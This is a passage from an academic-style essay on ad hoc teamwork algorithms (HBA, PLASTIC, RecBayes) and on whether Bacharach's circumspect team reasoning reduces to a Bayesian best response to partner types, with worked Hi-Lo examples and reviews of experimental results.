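But if the agent chooses Hi now, a copier will choose Hi in the round after. The chance of meeting Hi then rises to 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85, and choosing Hi again is worth 1.70. Adding up the best continuation in each case gives these values:

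| Rounds the agent looks ahead | Value of choosing Hi now | Value of choosing Lo now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 2.85 |

With a lookahead of three rounds, HBA chooses Hi, although it will almost certainly get nothing in the next round. It gives up about one point now to move a partner that probably copies it to the better equilibrium. A best response can therefore influence a partner's choices as well as adapt to them, if some of the hypothesised types react to the agent's actions.

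One limitation of HBA's lookahead is that the agent's beliefs stay fixed however far ahead it looks, because Pr(θ | H) depends on the actual history. HBA updates these beliefs after each real move, but it chooses each action without considering what it might learn.

Suppose that both players have chosen Lo so far, ten rounds remain, and the agent believes with probability 0.4 that its partner is a copier and with probability 0.6 that it always chooses Lo. The agent could choose Hi twice, then stay with Hi if the partner copies it and return to Lo if not. The first round would yield nothing and the second 0.8 on average. Each of the other eight would yield 2 with a copier and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.4, so the plan's expected total is 12, compared with 10 for choosing Lo throughout. HBA still chooses Lo, because with its belief fixed at 0.4 it expects at most 0.8 from any round of Hi.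 It would also never learn its partner's type, since both types answer Lo with Lo.

### HBA with people and in a foraging game

Albrecht tested HBA on visitors to the Royal Society's 2012 summer exhibition in London. Of 427 participants, 186 played the Prisoner's Dilemma and 241 played Rock-Paper-Scissors. Each played two matches of 20 rounds, one against HBA and one against a rival algorithm, without knowing which was which. The rival algorithms predicted a person's next move from how often that person had made each move in similar situations. Conditional Joint Action Learning (CJAL), the rival in the Prisoner's Dilemma, also took its own choices into account.

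HBA had only a handful of simple types. The five for the Prisoner's Dilemma included one that always cooperates and one that plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Albrecht expected people to switch between simple habits during a match. Under strict Bayesian updating, if a player does one thing that a type rules out, the product of probabilities for that type becomes zero and stays there, even if she adopts the type later. He therefore replaced the product with a weighted sum in which recent actions count for more. With his settings, actions more than about six rounds old did not count.

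In the Prisoner's Dilemma, HBA and CJAL earned about the same for themselves, but the players' combined payoff was significantly higher with HBA because its human partners earned more. In over 28 per cent of its matches, HBA and its human partner both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with CJAL. HBA had a selfish reason to cooperate because it looked up to ten rounds ahead and several of its types reward cooperation with cooperation, much as the agent in the Hi-Lo example had a reason to choose Hi.

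Playing Rock-Paper-Scissors against people, HBA won 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 44.0 per cent for Joint Action Learning (JAL), although their average payoffs did not differ significantly. HBA looked only one round ahead in this game, and Albrecht thinks it won more often because it detected sooner when people changed their approach. He estimates that they did so every two and a half rounds, but he based this on HBA's beliefs, so the estimate partly depends on which types he gave HBA. Albrecht acknowledges that the experiment did not follow all the usual protocols of behavioural economics. The players were whoever came to the stand, and their average age was about 17.

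His other test, level-based foraging, is closer to teamwork. Players move around a grid collecting food. Each player and each item has a level, and players standing next to an item can pick it up only if their levels add up to at least the item's level, so some items need several players to arrive together. Each player who helps pick up an item gets a reward equal to the item's level, and any step in which a player does not help pick up an item gives that player a reward of −0.01.

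HBA controlled one of three players on a ten-by-ten grid with eight items. It had four hypothesised types, such as a player that always heads for the nearest visible item and one that heads for the nearest item it could lift alone. Its real partners either followed similar rules but could not see as far, or were learning algorithms, so none exactly matched a hypothesised type. Each partner also had a 20 per cent chance of being "defective", meaning it changed type at random every 10 to 30 steps.

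Albrecht measured *flexibility*, the share of tasks that the group completed, and *efficiency*, the agent's average payoff per step in those tasks. HBA's flexibility was about 0.83, while three rival algorithms, JAL, CJAL and a learner called WoLF-PHC, scored between 0.73 and 0.75. With the standard Bayesian update, HBA was more than twice as efficient as its rivals, and with the weighted sum it was more than three times as efficient. Six people who each played the same 1,000 games completed all of them, and Albrecht reports that they also beat a version of HBA that had been told its partners' true types. He attributes this partly to their better planning.

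### PLASTIC

Albrecht wrote the types for both experiments by hand. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn types from experience, as someone who has played in many pick-up football matches has some idea of what strangers will do in the next one. Their algorithm is PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation).

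Before meeting a new team, a PLASTIC agent learns about each team it has already met, and its designer can add hand-written knowledge. The agent starts with a prior belief about which past team the new one resembles. It then repeatedly chooses an action, watches what its teammates do and revises its beliefs. The algorithm has two variants, which differ in what the agent learns in advance.

In PLASTIC-Model, the agent learns to predict teammates' actions by building a decision tree for each past team, which estimates the probability of each action from features such as the other players' positions. It then plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the more promising ones. For each simulated future, the agent draws one teammate model at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and keeps that model to the end. HBA's equations amount to drawing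 a new model at every step, so a simulated partner can copy in one round and act from habit in the next.

Planning of this kind needs a good simulation of the task and may be too slow when the task is complicated. In PLASTIC-Policy, the agent instead learns a complete policy for playing with each past team by trial and error. When it joins a new team, it works out which past team the new one most resembles and uses the policy it learned for that team.

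The agent no longer has a direct estimate of how likely each teammate action is, so it compares the results of actions. For each past team, it finds the stored situation closest to the present one and checks whether what happened next was similar in both cases. Mirsky and colleagues point out that if a new team mixes players from several old ones, PLASTIC-Model can reason about each player separately, but PLASTIC-Policy may have no suitable policy because it stores policies for whole teams.

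Both variants treat the teammates' behaviour as fixed. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the agent then aims for the best result it can get with these teammates, which may be well below what a good team could achieve.

### A slower way to change beliefs

PLASTIC does not use Bayes' rule to revise its beliefs. The models come from past teams, so they are probably all somewhat wrong about the new one, and strict updating would eliminate a generally good model after one action that it had ruled out. Barrett and colleagues instead multiply the belief in each model by

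1 − η(1 − p)

and then rescale so that the beliefs add up to 1. Here p is the probability that the model gave to the observed action, and η is a number no greater than one half that controls how fast beliefs change. In the football experiments it was 0.1. Even a model that called the observed action impossible then keeps 90 per cent of its weight.

In the repeated Hi-Lo game, the copier gave the partner's second action a probability of 1 and the creature of habit gave it 1/4. Bayes' rule raised the belief in the copier from 0.5 to 0.8. PLASTIC's rule, with η at 0.1, multiplies the creature of habit's weight by 0.925 and leaves the copier's unchanged, so the belief in the copier rises only to 0.52. It would take 18 such observations to reach 0.8. PLASTIC's rule gives the same result as adding (1 − η)/η to every predicted probability and then applying Bayes' rule. When η is 0.1, the added number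 is 9, so predictions of 1 and 1/4 become 10 and 9.25, and the belief changes little.

Barrett and colleagues report that informal tests favoured their rule when the true model was missing. They also state that the rule is guaranteed to find the true model when the set contains it, but this guarantee can fail when the partner acts at random. Suppose the partner is a creature of habit, and the agent compares this model with one in which the partner always chooses Lo. In four typical rounds, the partner chooses Lo three times and Hi once. With η at 0.1, the true model keeps 0.975³ × 0.925, or about 86 per cent, of its weight, while the false one keeps 90 per cent. Over a long game, the agent becomes convinced that its partner always chooses Lo. Albrecht's weighted sum has the same bias towards models that predict the most common action with certainty.

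The mistake wouldn't matter in Hi-Lo, where Lo is the right reply to either partner. It could matter in a task where an unlikely action by a partner would do a lot of harm.

### Forty-one student teams

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC-Model in the pursuit domain, in which four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid that wraps around at its edges. The agent replaced one of the predators, and its score was the number of captures in 500 steps.

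The baseline was a "match" condition, in which the agent did whatever the predator it replaced would have done, so the team acted as if it had not lost a member. This should be hard to beat when a team's strategy is good, but many of the strategies were poor. On a 20-by-20 grid, one hand-written team captured the prey 2.6 times with its own fourth member and 14.5 times when PLASTIC-Model took that place and knew how the other three behaved.

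On a five-by-five grid with one type of teammate, planning by simulation led to 91.7 captures, almost as many as the 92.8 from the exactly calculated optimal policy. The optimal policy took 12 hours to compute, while a whole game with simulated planning took less than 10 seconds.

The important tests used teams that computer science students had written for two workshops at Bar-Ilan University. The students' assignment was to catch the prey quickly, and nobody mentioned ad hoc teamwork to them. An agent that knew only four hand-written models averaged 13.4 captures with 29 of these teams, compared with 10.0 for the students' own predator. None of the four models was correct for these teams, but they were evidently accurate enough to plan with.

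Next, the agent learned a model of each of 28 student teams by watching it for 50,000 steps, and then joined the 29th. It again did better than the predator it replaced, though not as well as an agent given an exact model of its teammates' behavior. Students on the same course might write similar programs, so the researchers also tested the agent, using models learned from all 29 teams, with 12 teams from the previous year's workshop. It still did far better than the students' own predator.

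That makes 41 teams the agent had not met before, which is good evidence that behaviour learned from some partners can carry over to others. But all the teams were solving the same small problem, and they did not adapt to the agent over time.

Barrett and colleagues also let the agent watch its future teammates for 100 steps and combine these observations with its records of the other 28 teams. The agent made significantly more captures when the resulting model was added to its existing ones. Cutting the observation to ten steps did not make the model significantly worse. But when the agent used a model built from 100 steps of the new team alone, it did worse than the predator it had replaced.

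### Seven football teams

For PLASTIC-Policy, the researchers used half-field offense, a shortened form of simulated robot football. A group of attackers tries to score before the defenders win the ball, the ball leaves that half of the field, or 50 seconds pass. The agent joined attackers from one of seven teams. Six had entered the 2013 RoboCup simulation league, and the seventh was a publicly available team that many entrants build on.

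The agent had already played 100,000 practice attacks with each of these seven teams and learned a policy for each, although Barrett and colleagues call the teams previously unknown. It did not know which of the seven it had just joined. The experiment therefore tests how quickly an agent can recognise a familiar team, which is much easier than playing with a new one.

After five attacks, PLASTIC-Policy gave the correct team the highest probability about 90 per cent of the time. Within 25 attacks, it was scoring about as often as an agent that had been given the team's identity. The alternatives were a single policy trained on pooled data from all seven teams, and a "bandit" that tried the seven policies in turn and learned only from whether the team scored. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015), an earlier report of these experiments, also includes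 the score when the team played one attacker short.

| Share of attacks that ended in a goal | Two attackers, two defenders | Four attackers, five defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Team without the agent | 0.190 | 0.290 |
| Bandit after 100 attacks | 0.377 | 0.341 |
| One policy for all seven teams | 0.382 | 0.350 |
| Bandit after 10,000 or 20,000 attacks | 0.418 | 0.357 |

PLASTIC-Policy did significantly better than the single policy from the start when there were two attackers, and from the third attack when there were four. The bandit learned slowly because one goal or miss is weak evidence about a policy, whereas PLASTIC-Policy learned from every movement its teammates made. The single policy, which ignored who the teammates were, already provided most of the benefit of having the agent on the team, and recognising the team added a few goals per hundred attacks.

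### Recognising a team without seeing it clearly

HBA and PLASTIC both assume that the agent can see the state of the game, and HBA also requires it to see its partners' actions. A robot in a real building may see only what is near it. It could keep a belief about the hidden state as well as about its partner, and update both by Bayes' rule, but this soon becomes unmanageable. Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) report in *RecBayes* that an earlier method of this kind handled at most about 4,800 states, and that some of its policies took up to 12 hours to compute.

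RecBayes replaces the calculation with a trained neural network. The agent first practises with each known combination of team and task, learns a policy for it, and records its own actions and observations. The researchers then train a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, to identify the combination from such a record. When the agent joins a team, the network takes in each new observation and produces a probability for every known combination. The agent never has access to the full state or its teammates' actions, even in training.

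If the network learns its task perfectly, it outputs the posterior that Bayes' rule would give with a prior matching the mix of training examples. In training, however, the agent used a different policy with each team, so the network could learn to recognise the agent's own behaviour as well as the team's. When the network is in use, the agent's actions depend on its output, so an early wrong guess might reinforce itself. Bayes' rule avoids this because the agent's own choice is equally likely under every hypothesis. In the experiments, though, the network eventually identified the right team and task.

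Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes in level-based foraging and in a version of the pursuit game, on grids with up to 970,200 states. The agent could see only the five-by-five area around it. It had to recognise which of three strategies its team was using, which task the team was performing, or both. The tasks differed in the side from which each player had to approach a target. The table gives the average number of steps to finish in four of the twelve conditions, for the version of RecBayes that learns without a model of its environment:

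| | Original teammate | Agent told the team and task | RecBayes | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7×7, unknown team | 8.6 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 86.4 |
| Foraging, 10×10, unknown team | 11.5 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 230.2 |
| Foraging, 10×10, unknown task | 9.3 | 33.7 | 66.5 | 411.8 |
| Pursuit, 10×10, unknown task | 12.1 | 17.5 | 78.7 | 457.7 |

RecBayes performed only slightly worse when it did not know the team. Not knowing the task reduced its performance much more on the larger grids. The network identified tasks faster than teams, so a short period of uncertainty about the task probably does more harm than a longer one about the team.

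The researchers describe the results as near-optimal in 10 of the 12 conditions for this version, and in 11 for a second version that does learn a model of its environment. They count any score above 0.9 as near-optimal, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the original teammate scores 1. This standard is generous because random actions are so slow. For example, on the larger foraging grid with an unknown task, the second version scored 0.94 even though it took 33.9 steps, more than three times as long as the original teammate.

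RecBayes also acts on its beliefs in a different way. It mixes its policies in proportion to its beliefs, so if it gives a team a probability of 0.6, the policy for that team has a weight of 0.6 in each choice. A single round of Hi-Lo shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an agent believes with probability 0.6 that its partner always chooses Lo and with probability 0.4 that it always chooses Hi:

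| How the agent uses its belief | What it chooses | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the whole belief (HBA) | Hi | 0.80 |
| Policy for the most likely type (PLASTIC-Policy) | Lo | 0.60 |
| Policies mixed by belief (RecBayes) | Lo with probability 0.6, Hi with probability 0.4 | 0.68 |

Only HBA accounts for how much is at stake with each type. The other two rules need less computation, because the agent does no planning once it has its policies. All three lead to the same action when the agent is nearly certain of its partner's type, but they differ early in an interaction or whenever the evidence stays ambiguous.

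### Other recent changes

RecBayes still has a fixed list of teams, but other researchers have dropped the list. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes a move towards neural networks that compress a partner's behaviour into a set of numbers, so that a new partner can fall between familiar ones. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the stochastic Bayesian game the first comprehensive model of ad hoc teamwork with changing environments and unknown teammate behaviour, and notes that researchers have since extended it to open teams, whose members may come and go.

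Some recent agents use language models for parts of this process but keep its structure. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model classifies a teammate's type from its behavior in the cooking game Overcooked, and the agent then follows the best-response policy for that type. The agent in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) keeps a Bayesian belief about which skill its teammate is currently using. Its update explicitly allows the teammate to change skills between observations, so it can still use Bayes' rule with a changeable partner, whereas Albrecht had to replace the product of probabilities with a weighted sum.

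## Is circumspect team reasoning a best response to types?

Anyone who knows HBA may suspect that it already includes circumspect team reasoning. HBA works with any set of types, any prior and any payoff, so a designer could apparently turn it into a circumspect team reasoner by choosing these well. The argument would go like this:

1. ω is the prior probability of one more type of partner, the team reasoner.
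2. Outsiders are the other types, and the agent knows how they behave.
3. The team payoff U is the agent's reward.
4. HBA chooses the action with the highest expected reward, given its beliefs about its partner's type.
5. Therefore a circumspect team reasoner is HBA with one more type.

If this were right, team reasoning could contribute nothing to type-based ad hoc teamwork except a suggestion for its list of types. Neither literature seems to contain this argument. The assessment below is based on the definitions of the two methods and the published results it cites.

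### What the premises get right

The premise about outsiders is close to the truth. The circumspect schema takes outsiders' actions as given, and HBA takes every type's behaviour as given. If outsiders choose Hi a quarter of the time, the designer can add a type that does so. But it matters what kind of people or machines the outsiders are. Suppose outsiders always choose Lo while team reasoners choose Hi. An outsider who knew this and wanted the players' shared payoff would switch to Hi if ω were above one third. Above that threshold, outsiders who keep choosing Lo must be unaware of the team reasoners, want something else or follow a fixed habit. A simple program could easily fit one of these descriptions, but a thoughtful person who reasons as an individual probably would not.

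The premise about U is also acceptable, because a designer can set HBA to maximise any payoff. But sharing the team's payoff is not enough, as Gold and Sugden showed with the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agent still chooses only its own action.

The premise about ω has two other problems. HBA's prior is private, whereas team reasoners must roughly share their estimate of ω. The prior also concerns only the partner, but Gold and Sugden's calculation applies ω to the reasoner herself as well.

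The word "type" raises a more basic problem. "Acts for the team" is a valid type in a Bayesian game, but HBA's types have to specify how the partner behaves, and "acts for the team" does not. ω is the probability that the partner will follow the team's plan, so an agent can know ω without knowing what the plan is.

### A type without a policy

To add a team reasoner to HBA's list, the designer must therefore specify what a team reasoner does. Suppose the game is Hi-Lo with payoffs of 2 and 1, and outsiders always choose Lo. If the designer specifies Hi, Hi is worth 2ω to the agent and Lo is worth 1 − ω, so the agent chooses Hi when ω is above one third. If the designer specifies Lo, the agent chooses Lo whatever ω is. HBA works equally well with either entry and provides no way to choose between them.

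Listing two kinds of team reasoner, one who chooses Hi and one who chooses Lo, doesn't help because the designer would then need a prior for each, which is the missing p again. Defining a team reasoner as someone who best responds to the agent doesn't help either, because her choice would then depend on what she expects the agent to do, and the circular reasoning would start again.

A circumspect team reasoner avoids the problem by comparing whole plans. Each plan includes what her partner will do if he is a team reasoner too, so she settles his action and her own together. She relies on him to make the same comparison and reach the same answer, not on her choice causing his. HBA instead needs a prediction of what the partner will do before it can choose an action.

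*Planning in the We-mode* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2017) connects this difference to a wider dispute about what a rational agent should evaluate. Decision theory normally evaluates the act that a person could perform now. Team reasoning evaluates a combination of several people's acts, and justifies each act as part of the best combination. Planning similarly evaluates a combination of acts over time. The philosopher John Pollock argued that one act can be the first step of several plans, so it has no meaningful expected utility until the agent has decided which plan to follow. Paul Weirich replied that the value of an act already includes the future gains it makes possible, so the best plan calls only for acts that are themselves the best available.

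HBA treats its own future choices as Weirich recommends. When it values an action, it assumes that it will also choose the best action at the next step, so it finds a good plan by evaluating one act at a time. This works because the later choices are its own. HBA maximises over its own later actions but averages over its partner's. Hakli and Mäkelä suggest that one could see team reasoning as planning across individuals instead of across time, and in these terms HBA plans only across time.

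Weirich has also criticised team reasoning itself, because people who follow it may not maximise their own expected utility. This can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma if a player's utility is her own payoff. But if she wants U, the objection fails, for a reason that follows from Bacharach's formal model.

### Unreliable team interactions

Bacharach's 1999 paper called its model an *unreliable team interaction*, and Smerilli identifies this as the idea that his later book calls circumspect team reasoning. Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, a set of lecture slides, define such an interaction by:

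- a set of agents, each with a set of possible actions
- a set of possible teams, where a team may consist of one person
- a payoff function for each team
- a probability distribution over the team each agent is acting for, and over any signals they receive, which all the agents share.

An agent's type is the team she is acting for, so an outsider is acting for a team of one. A protocol for a team assigns each member an action for every signal, and a member follows it only if she is acting for that team. The interaction is in equilibrium when each team's protocol maximizes that team's expected payoff, given the other teams' protocols. Pacuit and Roy calculate this expectation *ex ante*, before anyone learns which team she is acting for.

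They then convert the interaction into a Bayesian game. The agents, actions, types and probabilities stay the same, and each agent receives the payoff of the team she is acting for. Pacuit and Roy call such an agent a *benefactor* of the team. She has the same preferences as the team but chooses only her own action. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of every player best responds to the other players' strategies.

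Pacuit and Roy give a short proof that each equilibrium of the unreliable team interaction is also an equilibrium of this Bayesian game. If a team cannot raise its expected payoff by changing its members' actions in any combination, it cannot do so by changing one member's action. A benefactor's payoff is the team's payoff, so she has no reason to change her action.

Weirich's objection therefore fails for someone whose own utility is U. If she expects the other team reasoners to follow the best protocol, doing her part in it already maximises her expected utility. The objection still applies to someone whose utility differs from U.

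Not every Bayesian equilibrium is an equilibrium of the unreliable team interaction, as Hi-Lo shows. Suppose that outsiders care only about choosing Lo, and so always choose it. If benefactors choose Lo too, none of them can gain by switching alone, so this is a Bayesian equilibrium at every value of ω. But when ω is 0.9, the pair would average 2 × 0.81 + 0.01 = 1.63 if benefactors chose Hi, compared with 1 if everyone chose Lo. Because the team has a better protocol, everyone choosing Lo is not an equilibrium of the unreliable team interaction.

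Benefactors can make the opposite mistake. When ω is 0.4 and benefactors expect each other to choose Hi, a benefactor gets 0.8 on average from Hi and 0.6 from Lo, so she chooses Hi. This is again a Bayesian equilibrium, but the pair averages 2 × 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.68, whereas it would get 1 for certain if benefactors chose Lo.

Pacuit and Roy use a Prisoner's Dilemma to show that the inclusion is strict, but their example doesn't work. With their payoffs, even a lone cooperator raises the team's average, so joint cooperation is the best protocol at every positive ω. They are still right that benefactors who do not reason as a team cannot rule out an equilibrium that is worse for the team.

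Raimo Tuomela distinguishes the *I-mode*, in which a person thinks as an individual, from the *we-mode*, in which she thinks as a member of a group. Someone in the I-mode can still adopt the group's goals, as a benefactor does. Tuomela holds that the we-mode cannot be reduced to the I-mode, and *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning* (Hakli, Miller and Tuomela, 2010) argues that Bacharach's mathematical results support him. The strict inclusion is a good reason to think that a shared goal is not enough to make I-mode reasoning equivalent to we-mode reasoning. It is less clear whether individuals could make up the difference with a further principle.

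Pacuit and Roy also prove that an equilibrium of an unreliable team interaction is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which each team is a player and its protocols are its possible actions. Circumspect team reasoning is therefore the team's best response to outsiders. The argument that it is an individual's best response to types goes wrong by grouping the other team reasoners with the outsiders, whose actions HBA can only predict.

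### Three thresholds

In Hi-Lo with payoffs of 2 and 1 and outsiders who always choose Lo, there are three different values of ω above which a team reasoner might think she should choose Hi.

The lowest threshold is ω = 1/3, where Hi becomes a best response to a partner who chooses Hi if he is a team reasoner. Hi has an expected payoff of 2ω. Lo's is only 1 − ω, because a player who switches to Lo fails to coordinate with any team reasoner who still chooses Hi.

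The next threshold is one half. Here the reasoner is certain that she is a team reasoner herself, and she compares two plans for the team. Under the Hi plan, the pair gets 2 if her partner is also a team reasoner and nothing otherwise, so the plan is worth 2ω. Under the Lo plan, the pair always gets 1. Lo is worth more than in the previous calculation because the partner would choose it too.

The earlier threshold of two thirds is the highest. It follows from Gold and Sugden's way of averaging, in which both players' membership is uncertain.

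All three thresholds have general formulas. As before, let G be the team's gain if both players leave the safe option and L its loss if only one does, and suppose outsiders always take the safe option.

| | Formula | Hi-Lo, 2 and 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma, 10, 8, 6 and 0 | Hi-Lo, 10 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to team reasoners who leave the safe option | L/(G + 2L) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
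| Best plan, own membership certain | L/(G + L) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Best plan, both memberships uncertain | 2L/(G + 2L) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The last column shows how much a benefactor can lose by treating other team reasoners' choices as fixed. When the payoffs are 10 and 9 and ω is one half, a benefactor who expects Hi from other benefactors gets 5 on average by choosing Hi and 4.5 by choosing Lo. She therefore chooses Hi, although she and her partner would get 9 for certain if benefactors chose Lo.

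The thresholds of one half and two thirds differ, although both compare the same two plans, because one counts team reasoners and the other counts pairs. If 100 pairs play the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, and ω is 0.6, then on average both players are team reasoners in 36 pairs, exactly one is in 48, and neither is in 16. If team reasoners choose Hi instead of Lo, 36 pairs gain 1 and 48 pairs lose 1, so Lo is the better plan. But the 36 pairs that gain contain 72 team reasoners, while the 48 that lose contain only 48. Most team reasoners are therefore in pairs that gain, and each of them, knowing only that she is a team reasoner, would prefer the Hi plan.

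The threshold is two thirds if each pair is counted once, and one half if each team reasoner is counted once, which gives double weight to pairs that contain two of them. Counting by team reasoner also leaves out the loss to outsiders, who average 1 when everyone chooses Lo but only 0.4 when team reasoners choose Hi.

Bacharach's theory does not settle which count a person should use once she finds herself thinking as a team member. Pacuit and Roy list as open this kind of question, about what is rational for someone who already knows her own type.

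### Which threshold suits a designed agent?

A machine built to reason as a team is a team member by design, so only its partner's membership is in doubt. If the partner also knows what the machine is, the right threshold for ω is one half. The difficulty about counting disappears because every interaction contains the machine once, and averaging over interactions gives 2ω for the Hi plan and 1 for the Lo plan.

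That answer depends on evaluating the plan with information that the machine and its partner both have. Suppose that ω is 0.4 and the partner is a team reasoner. She knows that they both are, so she values the Hi plan at 2 and the Lo plan at 1. The machine lacks this information and values Hi at 0.8, so it will choose Lo. If she acted on her private knowledge and chose Hi, they would get nothing. She should therefore work out which plan the machine can arrive at with the information it has, and do her part in that plan.

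Partners will often be unsure what kind of agent they have met. Let q be the probability that team-reasoning partners assign to the machine being a team reasoner, and suppose the machine knows q. If q is more than one half, the best plan is Hi when ω is above q/(3q − 1).

| Partners' probability that the agent team reasons (q) | Hi is the best plan when |
|---|---|
| 1 | ω is above 0.50 |
| 0.9 | ω is above 0.53 |
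| 0.75 | ω is above 0.60 |
| 0.6 | ω is above 0.75 |
| 0.5 or less | never |

A designer may therefore gain a good deal by making the agent's way of reasoning known. If ω is 0.7 and q is 0.6, team-reasoning partners will choose Lo, and the agent should too. If those partners become certain of how the agent reasons, the best plan changes to Hi, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.4.

Two other situations call for different thresholds. If a designer releases many copies of an agent into a population where agents meet at random, and ω is the share of copies, some copies will meet each other. A designer who wants the best average result over all interactions should then use a threshold of two thirds. The threshold should be one third if the partners' behaviour is already settled, for example if earlier team reasoners have always chosen Hi and will continue to do so whatever the new agent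 is like. The new agent is then joining someone else's plan, so it should choose a best response to what the others do.

### Repairing the agent

The tempting argument does point to a useful design. HBA can include a team-reasoning type if something else first works out what that type will do:

1. Estimate ω and q, and list the ways outsiders may behave, with a probability for each.
2. Find the protocol that gives the highest expected U.
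3. Add a "team reasoner" type to HBA's list, with ω as its prior and the partner's part of the protocol as its policy.
4. Use HBA to find the best response to the whole list.

This algorithm follows from the definitions, though it has not been published. The inclusion result ensures that the final step will not undo the second, because the agent's part in the best protocol is a best response to a partner who follows the protocol if she is a team reasoner and behaves as expected if she is not. HBA will therefore choose that part or something equally good.

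Suppose that ω is 0.4 and q is 1. If a designer assumed that team reasoners always choose Hi, the agent would choose Hi. A partner who was a circumspect team reasoner would choose Lo, as would an outsider, so the agent would get nothing. The repaired agent finds in the second step that the best protocol is Lo and assigns that policy to its team-reasoning type. It then chooses Lo and gets 1.

The final step is useful when the agent knows something that the team does not. Suppose everyone puts ω at 0.7 and q at 1, so the protocol is Hi. The agent then receives private evidence that this partner is probably an outsider, and lowers its own estimate of ω to 0.3. A team-reasoning partner will still choose Hi, because she doesn't know about the evidence. Hi is now worth 0.6 to the agent and Lo is worth 0.7, so HBA chooses Lo. This serves the team's objective better than keeping to a plan based on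 out-of-date information.

However, a team-reasoning partner who knows that the agent sometimes receives such evidence should allow for the chance that it will abandon Hi. Bacharach's 1999 model can represent this because its protocols depend on signals, so a plan might have each member choose Hi unless she receives a certain kind of evidence. The repaired agent would need such protocols in its second step. Hakli and colleagues make the related criticism that standard game theory and Bacharach's theory both pay too little attention to how people share information before they decide.

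The second step also requires the most computation. An agent can find a best response to a known policy by working backwards from the last round, but to find the best protocol it has to search over policies for both players. In five rounds of Hi-Lo, a deterministic plan specifies a choice after each possible sequence of the partner's earlier choices, which makes 31 choices in all. Each player therefore has about 2.1 billion possible plans, and there are about 4.6 billion billion pairs of plans. A good algorithm would not check every pair, but the number of pairs grows very quickly with the length of the task.

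When protocols tie, as they do with the nine ordinary levers, the second step cannot produce a policy for the team-reasoning type at all.

### Partners who have types in mind too

In some models of ad hoc teamwork, the partner is also uncertain about the agent. Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi (2016), in *Bayesian Markov Games with Explicit Finite-Level Types*, illustrate their model with a robot and a person collecting food. The robot and the person must lift one item together, but the person can lift another alone. Lifting the shared item gives each of them a payoff of 1.5, while the other item gives the person 1 and the robot nothing. The person may be "robophobic" and get only 1 from the shared item.

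The robot has beliefs about whether the person is robophobic and about what he believes, and he has similar beliefs about the robot. These layers stop at a finite depth because experiments suggest that people do not reason very far about each other's beliefs. Each player updates their beliefs after seeing what the other does.

This model is closer to team reasoning than HBA is, because nobody has to supply the partner's policy in advance. The algorithm searches for a set of strategies in which every type of each player best responds to the other player's strategy. The robot interprets the person's action using the probability that the strategy under consideration gives to that action.

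But mutual best response is the same test that benefactors pass in the converted Bayesian game, so bad equilibria can pass it too. In the food example, suppose the person is not robophobic but expects the robot to ignore the shared item. He will take the item he can lift alone. The robot then gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no positive reason to go to the shared item. They end up with a total of 1 when they could have had 3.

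Chandrasekaran and colleagues found several equilibria in one of their test problems, in which two devices share a communication channel. The best of these matched the optimal joint policy, which they had calculated by another method. They present this as a check that their algorithm works, but it is also what one would expect from the inclusion result. Because the equilibria include worse plans as well as the best joint plan, an agent that uses such a model still has to choose one of them, and its partner has to choose the same one.

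These models also require a lot of computation. In a five-step game with 64 types for a player, finding one equilibrium took more than a day. Merging types that behave alike reduced the number of types to 25 and the time to about 53 minutes.

### Could individuals simply choose the best equilibrium?

An individualist could accept all of this and still deny that teams need to reason. Benefactors could follow a further rule of playing whichever Bayesian equilibrium gives the highest expected team payoff.

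When there is one team and the outsiders' behaviour is fixed, this rule leads to the same choices as circumspect team reasoning. The team's best protocol is itself a Bayesian equilibrium, and no other equilibrium can be better for the team, because the protocol is the best of all possible plans. An observer therefore cannot tell from people's choices in such games whether they reason as a team or as benefactors who follow the rule. The rule also has the same problem of how to count. The threshold for Hi is two thirds if benefactors rank equilibria by the average over all pairs, and one half if they rank them by what a benefactor expects once she knows her type.

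This weakens the case that individual reasoning cannot reproduce team reasoning. The individualist lacks a reason for the rule, and Harsanyi and Selten admitted the same gap in their axiom. Team reasoning provides a reason by assuming that a group can be an agent.

The choice of explanation matters less to someone building a machine. The program has to pick a joint plan, and HBA has no step for this, whether the designer calls that step team reasoning or equilibrium selection. If the outsiders' behavior is fixed, the designer can search for the best protocol directly, without first finding all the equilibria, because the best protocol is always an equilibrium.

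Team reasoning does not entirely remove the selection problem either. Suppose that outsiders in Hi-Lo are individuals who want the shared payoff and best respond to what they expect, rather than acting out of habit. With ω at one half, the unreliable team interaction has one equilibrium in which everyone chooses Hi and another in which everyone chooses Lo. The Lo equilibrium holds because the team would average only 0.75 by switching to Hi while the outsiders stayed with Lo. The members of the team can settle on a plan, but they still need a belief about which equilibrium the outsiders expect.

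## Learning whether a partner team reasons

Bacharach's team reasoner chooses only once, so she has no chance to revise her value of ω. If two players meet repeatedly, each choice a player makes is evidence about how that player reasons. Bacharach's theory does not cover this, so the updates worked out here apply Bayes' rule to his definitions.

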